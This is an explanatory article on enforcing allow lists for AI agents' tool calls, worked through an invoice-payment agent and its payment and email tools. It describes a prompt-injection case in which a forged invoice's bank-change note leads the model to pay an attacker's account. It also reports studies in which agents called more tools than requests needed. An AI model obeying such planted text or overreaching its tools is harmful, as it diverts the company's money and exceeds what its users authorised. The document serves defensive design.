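# Checking AI agents' tool calls against an allow list: the check, the audit record and the cost of upkeep

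## What a tool call is and what an allow list decides

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with ordinary software. The model produces only text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and its arguments. The software around the model carries out these requests, for example by querying a database, sending an email or paying a bill. An allow list is one way to limit what an agent can do. It registers the tools that a given agent may call and sets limits on their arguments. Software checks each call against the list before running it. If the call matches an entry, it goes ahead. Otherwise the software refuses it, a rule that security engineers call default deny.

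The number of tools has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools change something in the outside world instead of only looking things up.

### The invoice agent

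For example, a company might get a few hundred supplier invoices a month. Each morning, a finance clerk starts an agent to go through the new invoices, pay the ones that are correct and due, and write to the supplier when something is missing. The agent has six tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| search_invoices | Finds invoices by supplier, date or status |
| read_invoice | Returns the text of one invoice, as the sender wrote it |
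| lookup_supplier | Returns the company's own record of a supplier, including its bank account |
| draft_payment | Prepares a payment, which a clerk must then release |
| send_payment | Pays at once |
| send_email | Sends a message to any address |

The payment tools need the company's key to its bank's payment service. The software around the model holds that key and attaches it to each request. The bank accepts any request that carries the key, whatever the account or the amount.

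Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation broadly enough to include low-risk reads, such as searches, since a read also needs someone's permission even if less can go wrong. Reading also matters for the invoice agent because whatever read_invoice returns goes straight into the model's input.

### How the model comes to call a tool

The model never contacts the bank itself. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the process into five steps, applied here to the invoice agent. First, the software sends the model the clerk's task and the definitions of the six tools. The model returns a tool call, such as read_invoice with an invoice number. The software runs the code behind read_invoice. It then sends the model the definitions, the original task, the call and the text of the invoice. Finally, the model returns either an answer for the clerk or another call, and if it returns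 a call, the loop repeats.

A tool definition consists mainly of a name, a description in prose and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. The schema for send_payment might require a supplier number, an invoice number, an account and an amount. A call would then look like this (without the metadata that goes with every request):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
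  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier_id": "S-2071",
      "invoice_id": "INV-5530",
      "account": "40112298",
      "amount": 18400.00
    }
  }
}
```

The schema settles whether the call is well formed. Any account number of the right type passes, whoever owns the account.

The format comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agents discover and call tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Under MCP, separate programs called servers provide the tools. The application that runs the model, called the host, reaches each server through a client, which sends one kind of request to list the server's tools and another to call one. The current specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol,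 2026), describes the design as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call tools automatically. It also allows the set of available tools to change over time. A release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) puts downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month. This figure shows how common the format has become, but it is a poor guide to the number of agents at work, since one project may download the same kit many times.

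The MCP specification requires servers to implement access controls and recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. It acknowledges, however, that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, so whoever builds the host or the server has to enforce them. In an Internet-Draft on MCP security, Mohiuddin reports that some servers answer tool calls without verifying authentication.

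### Authentication, authorisation and detection

When the call above reaches the software, someone responsible for the system could ask who is calling, what this caller may do, or whether the text behind the call looks malicious. These questions are separate, so a call can be acceptable on one and not on another.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of a person or other outside agent that makes a request. When the bank verifies the company's key, it confirms that the request came from software holding that key, but not that anyone in the finance department wanted this payment.

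An allow list decides authorisation, which is what the caller may do. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent mechanisms, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish this from availability, which is what an agent can invoke. All six tools are available to the invoice agent, but that does not mean it may pay any account or write to any address.

A detection filter, which may be a second language model, reads an invoice or a proposed call and estimates from the wording whether it contains an attack. Such a filter can be useful, but classifying an invoice as harmless does not authorize anyone to pay it. The filter can also miss fraud, because a fraudulent notice of new bank details can look exactly like an honest one from a supplier that has changed banks.

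Zhou and Zhang also treat the flow of information as something to control separately. An agent may be allowed to read a document but not to send it to anyone. An allow list that checks each call on its own can fail to enforce this. For example, it may allow an agent to read a supplier's record and to send an email, and the agent could then email the supplier's bank details to a stranger. Limiting the recipients would help, but it would not show where a message's contents came from.

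### Complete mediation and least privilege

The reasoning behind the allow list goes back to the shared computers of the 1970s. In *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of their paper, Saltzer and Schroeder describe an airline reservation agent who may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. The airline might still withhold the full passenger list from him, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. The airline knows who he is, but has given him only part of its authority.

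Their principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The check has to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, so authorisation depends on authentication but goes further. They advise designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. In the invoice agent's case, the software must check Tuesday's payment even if it permitted one on Monday, and a nightly script that retries failed payments needs the same check as the agent.

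Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. It limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. If a clerk releases every payment by hand, the invoice agent needs draft_payment but not send_payment.

Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent chooses its own route to a goal, and different routes need different permissions. The smallest set of permissions that will work depends on a plan that may not exist yet when someone writes the allow list. Complete mediation, which means checking every access, is also harder because one action by an agent can trigger effects in several other services, and a check on the first call may not cover them.

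### The confused deputy and prompt injection

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so staff had given it a licence to write files there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user supplied the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and let it write to the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

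The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to state which it was using for a given file. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Refusing every file in the directory could have blocked someone with legitimate access who wanted output there. Refusing the billing file by name would not have protected the other sensitive files, and staff would have had to change the compiler whenever they added one.

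The invoice agent is in much the same position. It works for the clerk, uses the company's key to the bank, and reads text from strangers. Suppose an attacker sends an invoice in the name of supplier S-2071, with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the £18,400 outstanding must go to account 77350164 today. The agent calls read_invoice, which adds the note to the model's input alongside the clerk's task. The model then writes a send_payment call with the new account number. The software attaches the key, and the bank finds it valid and sends the money, so the attacker doesn't need to steal the key.

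This is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way round authorisation, a variant of Hardy's problem in which the agent acts on untrusted content with a human user's authority. They hold that the right person must have authorised the specific action, within the scope that person intended, and that a credential alone is not enough.

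Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish information that can inform a decision from information that can grant authority. An invoice can show the amount owed, and the company's supplier record can provide evidence of where to send the payment. Neither can authorize an exception to the company's rules just because the model has received its text.

An entry for send_payment that accepts only the account in the supplier record would stop the fraudulent payment, however convincing the attacker's note was. A list that contains only tool names would let the payment through, because send_payment is on the list.

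Hardy himself raised a more awkward objection when he left readers the exercise of showing that access lists do not solve the confused deputy problem. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and carries the authority to use it, so that a program has to specify which authority it means to use. An allow list has no such link to the person behind the request, so it limits what an injected instruction can achieve but does not show whose instruction the model followed. If the attacker's note asked only for early payment of a genuine invoice to the genuine account, the call could match the entry and the money would go out before the clerk wanted it to.

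### Why the check sits outside the model

Instructing the model to pay only the accounts in the supplier record would take less work than an allow list and may well help, but the model reads that instruction in the same input as the invoice. Zhou and Zhang contrast this with conventional systems, where programmers fix the possible calls in code and keep the control logic separate from untrusted data. An agent works out its next step from text that mixes instructions with untrusted data.

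An agent can also go beyond its task without an attacker, because it chooses its own steps. Zhou and Zhang note that finishing the job does not show that the agent stayed within the authority the user gave it.

A separate program that compares two account numbers gives the same result however the invoice is worded, and people can read and test it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple because ordinary use rarely exercises improper access paths, so it will not reveal the flaws that allow them. Someone has to read the mechanism line by line to find those flaws, which nobody can do with a large language model.

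A program can check a tool call against an allow list before the call runs, because the model only writes the call and other software executes it. In the Model Context Protocol architecture, the host is responsible for enforcing security policy, but the check can also happen elsewhere.

The agent must have no way around the check, wherever the check sits. If the invoice agent could also run commands on the machine that stores the bank key, it could contact the bank directly without being checked against the list. Saltzer and Schroeder add that one must ask who can change the rule about who may open a file, as well as who can open the file, and then who can grant the power to change that rule. An agent with write access to its own allow list could add any call to it, so the list would not effectively restrict the agent.

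### The two errors

The control can allow a call that it should refuse. The simplest cause is an entry that permits more than the job needs, such as send_payment to any account. Calls that are acceptable individually can also add up to an unacceptable total. For example, twenty payments of £900 would all pass a limit of £1,000 per payment, but they total £18,000. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such accumulated effects as one of the main gaps in current systems.

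An allow list can also refuse a call that it should allow, which is a false denial. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this was the safer way to fail, so they argued for basing access on permission instead of exclusion, a principle they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. A mistake in a scheme of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which people quickly notice, whereas a mistake in a scheme of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

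With an agent, the refusal may be less visible than they assumed. The software can return it to the model as an error message. The model may then try another tool or give up on that invoice while the clerk is busy elsewhere, and the company might first learn of the problem from an unpaid supplier.

Reducing one error can easily increase the other. Hardy recalls that at Tymshare, each clause that allowed access to a new category of files created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time he wrote the rule down, it contained fourteen boolean operators. The invoice agent can have the same problem with a single rule. If supplier S-2071 really does change banks, the entry that stopped the fraud will also block legitimate payments until somebody updates the supplier's record.

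## Drawing up the list: what each entry should say

Both errors come from what someone wrote in the list or left out of it. The person who draws up the invoice agent's list has to find out which tools the agent can reach, identify each one exactly and judge what it can do. Then they limit each tool's arguments and add an owner's name and an expiry date to its entry.

### Finding and identifying the tools

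The inventory should cover every tool the agent can reach, including those it has never called. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, counts all of these tools as part of the agent's privileges. When a tool is added to AWS's gateway, which connects agents to tools, any agent that reaches the gateway can use it immediately unless a separate policy restricts it. An inventory copied from a design document can therefore miss tools, so it is safer to query each running server for its current list. If the payments server also offers cancel_payment, someone has to decide whether the invoice agent needs it. The guidance calls for a stricter review of remote servers because they connect the agent to services outside the organisation's control.

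Each entry gives the server, the tool name, the approved version and a hash of the tool definition. The server is included because two servers can each offer a tool named send_email. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the definition's text, so it changes if the publisher rewrites the description without changing the version number. This matters because the model reads the description when it chooses a tool. Storing the hash and treating any later difference as a change that needs approval is called pinning. The hash does not cover the code behind the tool, which can change while the definition stays the same.

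### Working out what a tool can do

A simple scheme classifies tools by effect as read, write or irreversible. The invoice agent's search_invoices, read_invoice and lookup_supplier only read. Its draft_payment writes, but a clerk can discard the draft. Both send_payment and send_email are irreversible, because no later call can undo a payment or an email. The rest of the entry should be stricter for tools with more serious effects.

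MCP servers can label their own tools. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post lists four labels, which show whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it deals with outside systems. The defaults are cautious, so an unlabelled tool counts as one that may make destructive changes. But every label is only a hint from the server, and a dishonest server could label a payment tool as read-only. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a system for authorising tool calls, therefore separates the catalogue the agent sees, which may contain third-party descriptions, from the manifest used for the check. The manifest lists reviewed tools with their schemas, effect classes and sensitive arguments.

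A reviewer who does not trust the labels can examine the tool before admitting it. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) measured how much evidence this takes, using eight benign and eight malicious MCP-style tools. The malicious ones were real open-source tools that had been altered. They kept their original descriptions and still did their advertised jobs, but one, for example, also sent database records to a remote address. Comparing definitions would probably not have exposed them.

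The researchers started with each tool's description and added a trace of its operating-system calls, a record of what the tool did when run against mock services, and an analysis of its source code. They then applied a set of logical rules to this evidence to reach a verdict.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
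| With system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| With mock execution | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| With source analysis | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

With descriptions alone, the rules did no better than chance. They did best with mock execution, reaching an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 combines missed and mistaken rejections in one number). Source analysis caught one more malicious tool but also led the rules to reject two benign ones. One of these was a terminal controller, an administrative tool that can run other programs, execute code and capture the screen. Ravindran and Deochake find this rejection defensible under a cautious policy but still count it as an error.

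Whether such a tool is acceptable depends on the agent. A terminal controller does not belong on the invoice agent's list, but an agent that maintains servers may need one. The vetting did not take any task into account, so it could not make this distinction. The rules also allowed a tool to be admitted with restrictions, and every benign tool that was not rejected received this verdict. Vetting may therefore lead to a narrow entry more often than to a plain yes or no. With only sixteen tools, the percentages are weak evidence about tools in general.

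### The entry for send_payment

The amount in a send_payment call has no currency, so the entry has to specify one. This entry covers payments from the company's euro account.

```yaml
agent: invoice-agent
server: payments.example.internal
tool: send_payment
version: 2.3.1
definition_hash: "sha256:9f2c..."
effect: irreversible
arguments:
  supplier_id: in the supplier register
  invoice_id: an open invoice from supplier_id
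  account: equal to the registered account of supplier_id
  amount: above 0 and at most 500.00 EUR
max_calls_per_day: 20
above_a_limit: hold until a finance clerk approves this call
owner: head of accounts payable
reviewed: 2026-10-05
expires: 2027-04-05
```

| Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| agent | Use of this permission by another agent, such as one that answers customer mail |
| server, tool | Confusion with a tool of the same name on another server |
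| version, definition_hash | Calls to a release or definition that nobody has reviewed |
| effect | Routine handling of a call that nobody can undo |
| supplier_id, account | Payment to a stranger, as in the forged notice of new bank details |
| invoice_id | Payment to a supplier who has no open invoice |
| amount | A large loss in a single call |
| max_calls_per_day | A long run of small payments, whether from an attack or a faulty loop |
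| above_a_limit | Large payments without a human decision, and outright refusal of large but legitimate ones |
| owner | A refusal or change that nobody is responsible for dealing with |
| reviewed, expires | A permission that outlasts the job or the last review |

Together, the two limits allow at most 10,000 euros a day to leave the account without a clerk's approval. But an agent could still pay a 9,000-euro invoice without a clerk seeing it, by splitting it into eighteen payments of 500 euros that each match the entry. A company that wants to prevent this can also require each payment to equal the amount outstanding on the invoice.

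The entry ties the account to one supplier and one invoice because a rule that accepted any registered payee would still allow payments to be diverted to the wrong registered payee. In tests of *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, none of the banking attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded by the official count, but text planted by the attacker still diverted some payments to known payees. An attacker who is a registered supplier, or works with one, could profit from that.

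The source of the permitted value also matters. Li and colleagues allow three sources for an argument: an exact value from the user's request or a trusted record, a value from a named field in the output of a named tool, or, if the argument carries no authority, the agent's free choice. For send_payment, the account has to come from the supplier record. If the entry accepted any account number in the output of read_invoice, the forged invoice would satisfy it.

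Tools that only read data need limits too. Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege to the data a tool returns to the model by removing sensitive fields. The entry for lookup_supplier could, for instance, let the tool return bank details only for suppliers with an open invoice.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example of a similar rule in Cedar, a policy language. The rule permits one user, John, to call one refund tool when the amount is below 500. But the stated requirement is "$500 or less", so the rule would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is easy to make, so whoever writes the send_payment entry should test it with 500.00 as well as with amounts on either side.

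The conditions in such a rule may also cover less than the entry requires, because the only information AWS gives them about the call is its input arguments. Other software therefore has to keep count of the day's payments and look up the supplier's registered account.

AWS recommends that each registry entry record the tool name, approved version, required permissions, data classification, review date and expiry date, and that expired tools be removed automatically. Its list does not include an owner, but an expiry date works badly without one. The agent could lose send_payment because nobody was responsible for deciding whether to re-approve it.

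### How wide an entry should be

An allow-list entry can cover much more than one tool with fixed limits. *Configure Tool Policies*, from the software company JFrog, explains that an administrator of its registry for MCP servers can allow a whole server, an exact tool name, or all names that match a pattern. Adding argument limits gives a fourth option.

| Width | Example | What it lets through |
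|---|---|---|
| Server | Everything on the payments server | All current tools and any that the publisher adds later |
| Name pattern | ^get_.* | Every current or future tool whose name starts with get_ |
| Tool name | send_payment | Any arguments that the tool accepts |
| Tool with argument limits | The entry above | Only calls within the limits |

Allowing a whole server takes the least work and gives the publisher the most control over what the agent can do. According to JFrog's documentation, this setting also approves tools added in future updates.

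A pattern prevents some false denials but can allow tools that nobody has reviewed. JFrog recommends patterns as a way to "future-proof" a policy against minor updates. If a publisher renames get_invoice to get_invoice_v2, the pattern still matches, while an entry with the exact name would cause a false denial. But if the publisher later adds get_bank_credentials, the pattern allows that tool too, without any review. The get_ prefix is only a naming convention, so it doesn't guarantee that a tool only reads data.

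An entry that gives only a tool's exact name keeps out new tools but allows any arguments, so it would not stop the payment to the forged account. Argument limits would stop it, but they take longer to write and are more likely to become wrong when the tool's schema or the company's work changes. The exact name may be enough for search_invoices, but argument limits are worth the extra work for a tool that moves money.

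### What agents do with surplus permissions

A wide entry would matter less if agents called only the tools they needed. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and smart homes, with six tools in each. Two annotators read each request literally and marked the smallest set of tools that would satisfy it. A request to check a balance, for example, needs only get_checking_balance. Each request had a precise, a moderate and a vague wording, which made 720 episodes. Seven models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families ran each episode three times under each of six prompts, for a total of 90,720 runs.

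With no instruction about scope, every model called more tools than the request needed. The ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 to 2.39, and the models made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per episode on average. When the prompt listed exactly the tools that the request needed, the ratio fell to 0.96, and the models still called 95% of the needed tools. Telling the models to access only the minimum data lowered the ratio to 1.18, but they called only 86% of the needed tools.

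Zhang and colleagues then added surplus tools to the permitted list. Excess calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of surplus tools, while the models still called about the same share of the tools they needed. A company that checks only whether its invoices get paid might therefore never notice that its list permits too many tools.

The kind of extra tools an agent has also seems to matter. In separate runs without a permission list, excess calls stopped rising once the models had about 24 tools, because most of the additional tools were unrelated to the request. The models made more calls to related tools. This counts against server-wide entries, since the tools on one server usually concern the same kind of work. It also counts against patterns. All eighteen tools that the paper describes for banking, healthcare and smart homes have names that start with get_. In banking, the pattern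 ^get_ would let an agent that only needs a balance fetch the account holder's address and the last four digits of their social security number.

These lists were part of the prompt, and no software enforced them. Two of the models occasionally called tools outside even the exact list. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) also found that the three models it tested could not reliably keep to a list of authorised tools in their instructions. A check outside the model would stop calls to unlisted tools, but it would still allow calls to surplus tools that are on the list. The completion figure counts only whether a model chose the needed tools, not whether the arguments were right or the task succeeded. People who judged 340 of the excess calls considered 71.2% unwanted but 11.8% wanted.

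The result is hard to apply mainly because someone must know which tools a request needs before the agent starts in order to write the exact list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely know this, and they treat the figures for the exact list as an upper bound. The invoice agent is an easier case than a general assistant because it does much the same job every morning, but it still needs send_email only on some days.

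### Why a deny list is weaker

A deny list blocks the listed tools and allows all others, including any that are added later. JFrog offers this option, which may appeal to a company because the right allow list is hard to know in advance. But if the company denies send_payment and the publisher later adds schedule_payment, the agent can use the new tool immediately. Under an allow list, it would have to wait until someone approved the tool.

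Whoever writes a deny list has to think of every route to a harmful result, including routes that do not exist yet. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 deny lists from real software projects and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% did not fully block what they were meant to. If a call is missing from an allow list, it is refused, which Saltzer and Schroeder considered the safer way to fail. Deny rules are still useful on top of an allow list, for instance to block a compromised version of a tool immediately.

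### Where entries come from

Writing entries by hand suits send_payment, because the limits come from the finance department's rules and a clerk can check them. But people without technical experience may put off deciding what to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed 113 participants without a professional software background. Some approved each action themselves, some left the review to a model, and some wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for different kinds of consequence. The participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In that group, 148 actions that went beyond the original request still ran, 133 of them after a participant approved them.

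This was an exploratory analysis, and finance staff may be more careful with company money. It still suggests that the approval step in the send_payment entry will work only if clerks have time to look at each request. If the 500-euro limit sends them dozens of routine payments a day, they may start approving them without reading them. Handwritten rules also take a lot of work to produce. Ravindran and Deochake found that evaluating their rules took negligible time compared with the effort of designing them, defining exceptions and checking the results.

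The company can draw up entries with less effort by recording the agent's calls for a few weeks and working from the logs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes a related system, Agent-Sentry, which limits calls according to learned behaviour and the user's intent. Logs can reveal a necessary tool that nobody thought of. But they also contain unnecessary calls, which the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest are common, and they can miss work that comes up once a year. Someone still has to decide which of the recorded calls the agent should be allowed to repeat.

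A list based on the task's plan can be much narrower. In ToolFence, a separate language model turns the user's request into permissions before the agent starts work. This model receives the request and the reviewed manifest but no invoices, emails or web pages, so text an attacker has planted in them cannot influence it at this stage. If the user asks to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the resulting permission covers one payment of that amount to that recipient. A payment to anyone else fails the check, as does a second payment to BillPay.

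This works best when the request contains the details. The clerk's instruction to pay all invoices that are correct and due doesn't include recipients or amounts, so those limits still have to come from company records. If the plan leaves out a step that turns out to be necessary, the list blocks legitimate work until someone extends it. ToolFence sends a call that isn't on the list to another isolated model, which can approve an addition. Surapani and colleagues warn that permissions can also end up broader than the user intended, because a request can be ambiguous or a prompt manipulated.

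Finally, a model can propose the entries for people to review. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a commercial feature that lets teams write a rule in ordinary language and converts it to Cedar, a policy language. In an example from AWS, a sentence that allows certain users to transfer less than $10,000 becomes a rule with the same limit.

Longer requirements are harder to convert into rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model working directly from 372 written policies produced fully correct rules for fewer than one in six. Its most common failure was producing no rule, which a reviewer would notice. A process that split the work into steps did better. On the 77 policies for which both methods produced code, the direct model's code always compiled but included the necessary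 ownership condition in only two of five cases. The sample is small, but the error is serious because a rule with a missing condition can run normally while allowing too much. Progent, which *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes, lets a model draft and update rules but requires approval for any that expand the agent's privileges.

For the invoice agent, someone who understands the company's payments should approve every entry for an irreversible tool, whoever or whatever drafted it. Logs can help find missing or unused read tools, and a plan can narrow the list further for one morning's run. If the plan calls for a tool not on the list, the owner should decide whether to add it, since the clerk who started the agent may only want the invoices paid.

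## Checking each call before it runs

The entry for send_payment has no effect until software compares a call with it. The check has two parts, which may be separate programs. The enforcement point intercepts the call, then passes it on or blocks it. The policy engine compares the call with the rules and returns a verdict. The engine cannot block the call itself, so the check fails if the enforcement point does not act on the verdict. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, a gateway sits between the agents and all their tools. For each call, it sends the policy engine the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and details of the session.

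### The steps of the check

1. Intercept the call after the model has written it and before any of the tool's code runs.
2. Establish which agent sent the call and which user it is working for, using credentials that the model cannot write.
3. Normalise the arguments, so that the same request always has the same form, and refuse a call that does not fit the input schema.
4. Find the entry for this agent, server and tool. If there is none, or it has expired, refuse the call.
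5. Compare the tool's current version and definition hash with the approved ones, and refuse the call if either differs.
6. Test each argument against the entry's limits. Fetch trusted values, such as a supplier's registered account, directly from the company's records.
7. Test the rate limits, such as 20 payments a day.
8. Combine the results. A denial overrides any number of permissions, and so does a rule that requires approval, unless another rule denies the call.
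9. Return allow, ask or deny, with a reason.
10. Write the decision record.
11. If the verdict is allow, execute exactly the call that passed the check.

In outline, the code looks like this:

```python
def handle(raw_call, session):
    try:
        agent, user = identify(session)
        call = normalise(raw_call)        # a read-only copy
        verdict, reason = decide(agent, user, call)
        write_decision_record(agent, user, call, verdict, reason)
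    except Exception:
        return refuse("check_failed")
    if verdict == "allow":
        return execute(call)              # the copy, not raw_call
    if verdict == "ask":
        return hold_for_approval(agent, user, call)
    return refuse(reason)

def decide(agent, user, call):
    entry = find_entry(agent, call.server, call.tool)
    if entry is None or entry.has_expired():
        return "deny", "no_valid_entry"
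    if current_definition(call) != (entry.version, entry.definition_hash):
        return "deny", "definition_changed"
    results = test_arguments(entry, user, call)
    results += test_rates(entry, call)
    results += test_deny_rules(agent, user, call)
    for verdict in ("deny", "ask"):
        for result in results:
            if result.verdict == verdict:
                return verdict, result.reason
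    return "allow", "within_entry"
```

For the first step, many agent frameworks already provide a hook, which is a point where the framework runs someone else's code and waits for the answer. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification for this kind of check that uses such a hook. An injected instruction can cause the model to write a call, but the call still has to go through the hook. This depends on the framework running the hook every time, which Uchibeke assumes because the checking algorithm cannot guarantee it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes Aegis, a firewall for tool calls that instead modifies the client libraries agents use to reach a model. The agent's own code stays the same, but Aegis does not intercept calls that bypass those libraries.

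The user's identity has to come from the session because the model could write any name into an argument. An invoice could also contain an instruction to add that the finance director had approved the payment. Surapani and colleagues warn that a rule based on attributes like these may rely on facts supplied by the model it is supposed to restrict.

Mistakes in normalising the arguments can make the check refuse legitimate calls or allow calls it should block. If the model writes the account as "4011 2298" and the supplier record has "40112298", a plain comparison refuses a legitimate payment. For the same reason, a deny rule that blocks account 77350164 would not match "7735 0164", and the call would go through.

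The check also needs a rule for arguments that a call leaves out. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), a study of how changes to tools affect permissions, tests each argument's effective value. This is the value in the call, or the schema's default if the call gives none, or a marker meaning that the server decides if there is no default either. It also distinguishes a missing value from a null value and an empty string, since a server may treat them differently. Suppose the account were optional in send_payment, and the payments server used the last account paid when the call left it out. The check would have no account to compare, so the entry should refuse the call.

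An attacker might also hide a value deep inside nested arguments. Aegis reads text up to 32 levels deep and up to 10,000 strings per call, and flags a call as suspicious if it exceeds either limit. For send_payment, a simpler solution is a schema that accepts only four plain values.

The check should compare versions and hashes on every call. As Ameur and colleagues point out, an MCP server may announce a changed tool list mid-session, so a comparison made when the agent started could be out of date.

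Rate limits need a counter that every copy of the checking software shares. If the limit is 20 payments and two copies each read a count of 19 at the same moment, both may allow another payment. The software therefore has to reserve a place in the count as it decides, and release it if the call does not go ahead. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) counts only allowed calls, so an attacker can't use up the day's limit with calls that the gateway refuses.

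The order of verdicts matters when a call breaks more than one rule. A payment of 600 euros to an unregistered account exceeds the amount limit, which requires a clerk's approval, and also fails the account rule, which requires a refusal. If the software returned the first result it found, it could send the payment to a clerk, who might approve the fraud in a hurry. The Open Agent Passport's algorithm avoids this by checking for refusals first, then for rules that require approval. But its reference implementation did not yet include the approval step when Uchibeke described it.

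Finally, the software has to send the copy that it checked, not the original text. Suppose a call contains the account argument twice, first with the registered number and then with the attacker's. If the check reads the first value and the software forwards the original text, a payments server that reads the last value could pay the attacker even though the check worked as intended.

### Two payments of 320 euros

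Suppose supplier S-2071 has sent invoice INV-5561 for 320 euros. The company's records give the supplier's account as 40112298, and the agent has made six payments so far today. In the first case, the agent takes the account from lookup_supplier. In the second, the invoice contains a note about new bank details, and the agent uses account 77350164 from that note.

| Step | Registered account | Account found only in the invoice |
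|---|---|---|
| Agent and user | invoice-agent, for the finance clerk | The same |
| Normalised account | 40112298 | 77350164 |
| Entry | Found and still valid | The same |
| Version and hash | Both match | The same |
| Supplier and invoice | S-2071 is registered and INV-5561 is open | The same |
| Account | Matches the supplier's record | Does not match |
| Amount | 320 euros, under the limit of 500 | The same |
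| Payments today | This would be the seventh of 20 | The same |
| Verdict | Allow | Deny: account_not_registered |
| Result | The software sends the payment | The model receives a refusal |

The calls differ in one argument, and one comparison is enough to decide whether each may run. In a public contest that Uchibeke ran, participants got a model to write transfers that the policy engine then blocked.

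The check must look up the registered account itself. If it accepted an account number that the agent passed along from an earlier tool result, a misled model could supply the attacker's number both as the registered account and in the call being checked, and the two would match.

The refusal goes back to the model, which may try again with draft_payment, so that tool's entry needs the same account rule. Otherwise the forged account could reach the clerk as an ordinary draft, and the company would depend on the clerk noticing it. The reason code also helps, because a message that the account is not the registered one gives the model something accurate to report to the clerk, while a general failure message may only lead it to retry.

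If the supplier really has changed banks, the second refusal is a false denial, and someone has to confirm the change with the supplier before updating the record.

### Six places for the enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues describe six places where software can stop a call, from beside the model to inside the service that carries it out.

| Place | What it can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
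| Beside the model | The tool's name, schema and arguments | Calls that take another route escape it |
| In the software that runs the agent's loop | The task, earlier steps and any helper agents | It works only within that framework |
| In a wrapper around a tool | The tool's arguments | It cannot see hidden side effects |
| In the tool server or a gateway | The operation, its target and the credentials sent with it | It may not know the task, or that untrusted text led to the call |
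| At the operating system or a sandbox | Files, network connections and processes | It cannot tell whether the task justifies an email or a payment |
| In the target service | The operation and the resource it affects | It often knows only who holds the credential |

Their comparison shows that, compared with a check near the resource, a check near the model has more information about why a call was made but is easier to get around.

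The software that runs the invoice agent's loop has a record that the clerk asked for invoices to be paid and that the agent has just read one from an outside sender. The bank receives only a valid key, an account and an amount. But every payment must go through the bank, whereas a script with the key can bypass the agent's loop.

Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers, each checking the information available to it, but a small company may not want to maintain five or six. For the invoice agent, the company could reasonably put the main check in a gateway that also holds the bank key, and have the loop pass the session's verified user to the gateway. If the bank lets the company set its own payment limits, those would be a second barrier that still works if the gateway has a fault.

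A sandbox confines a program to certain files and connections. It could keep the agent from reading the file that contains the bank key, but it couldn't check a payment sent over a connection the agent is allowed to use.

### Why hiding a tool is not enough

The software could also leave send_payment out of the definitions that it sends to the model. This is worth doing when the agent never needs the tool, since a model is less likely to call a tool whose definition it hasn't received. But the model can still write the name, because the tool may have appeared earlier in the session or an invoice may contain instructions to call send_payment, including the arguments. If the software runs any tool the model names, it will run send_payment.

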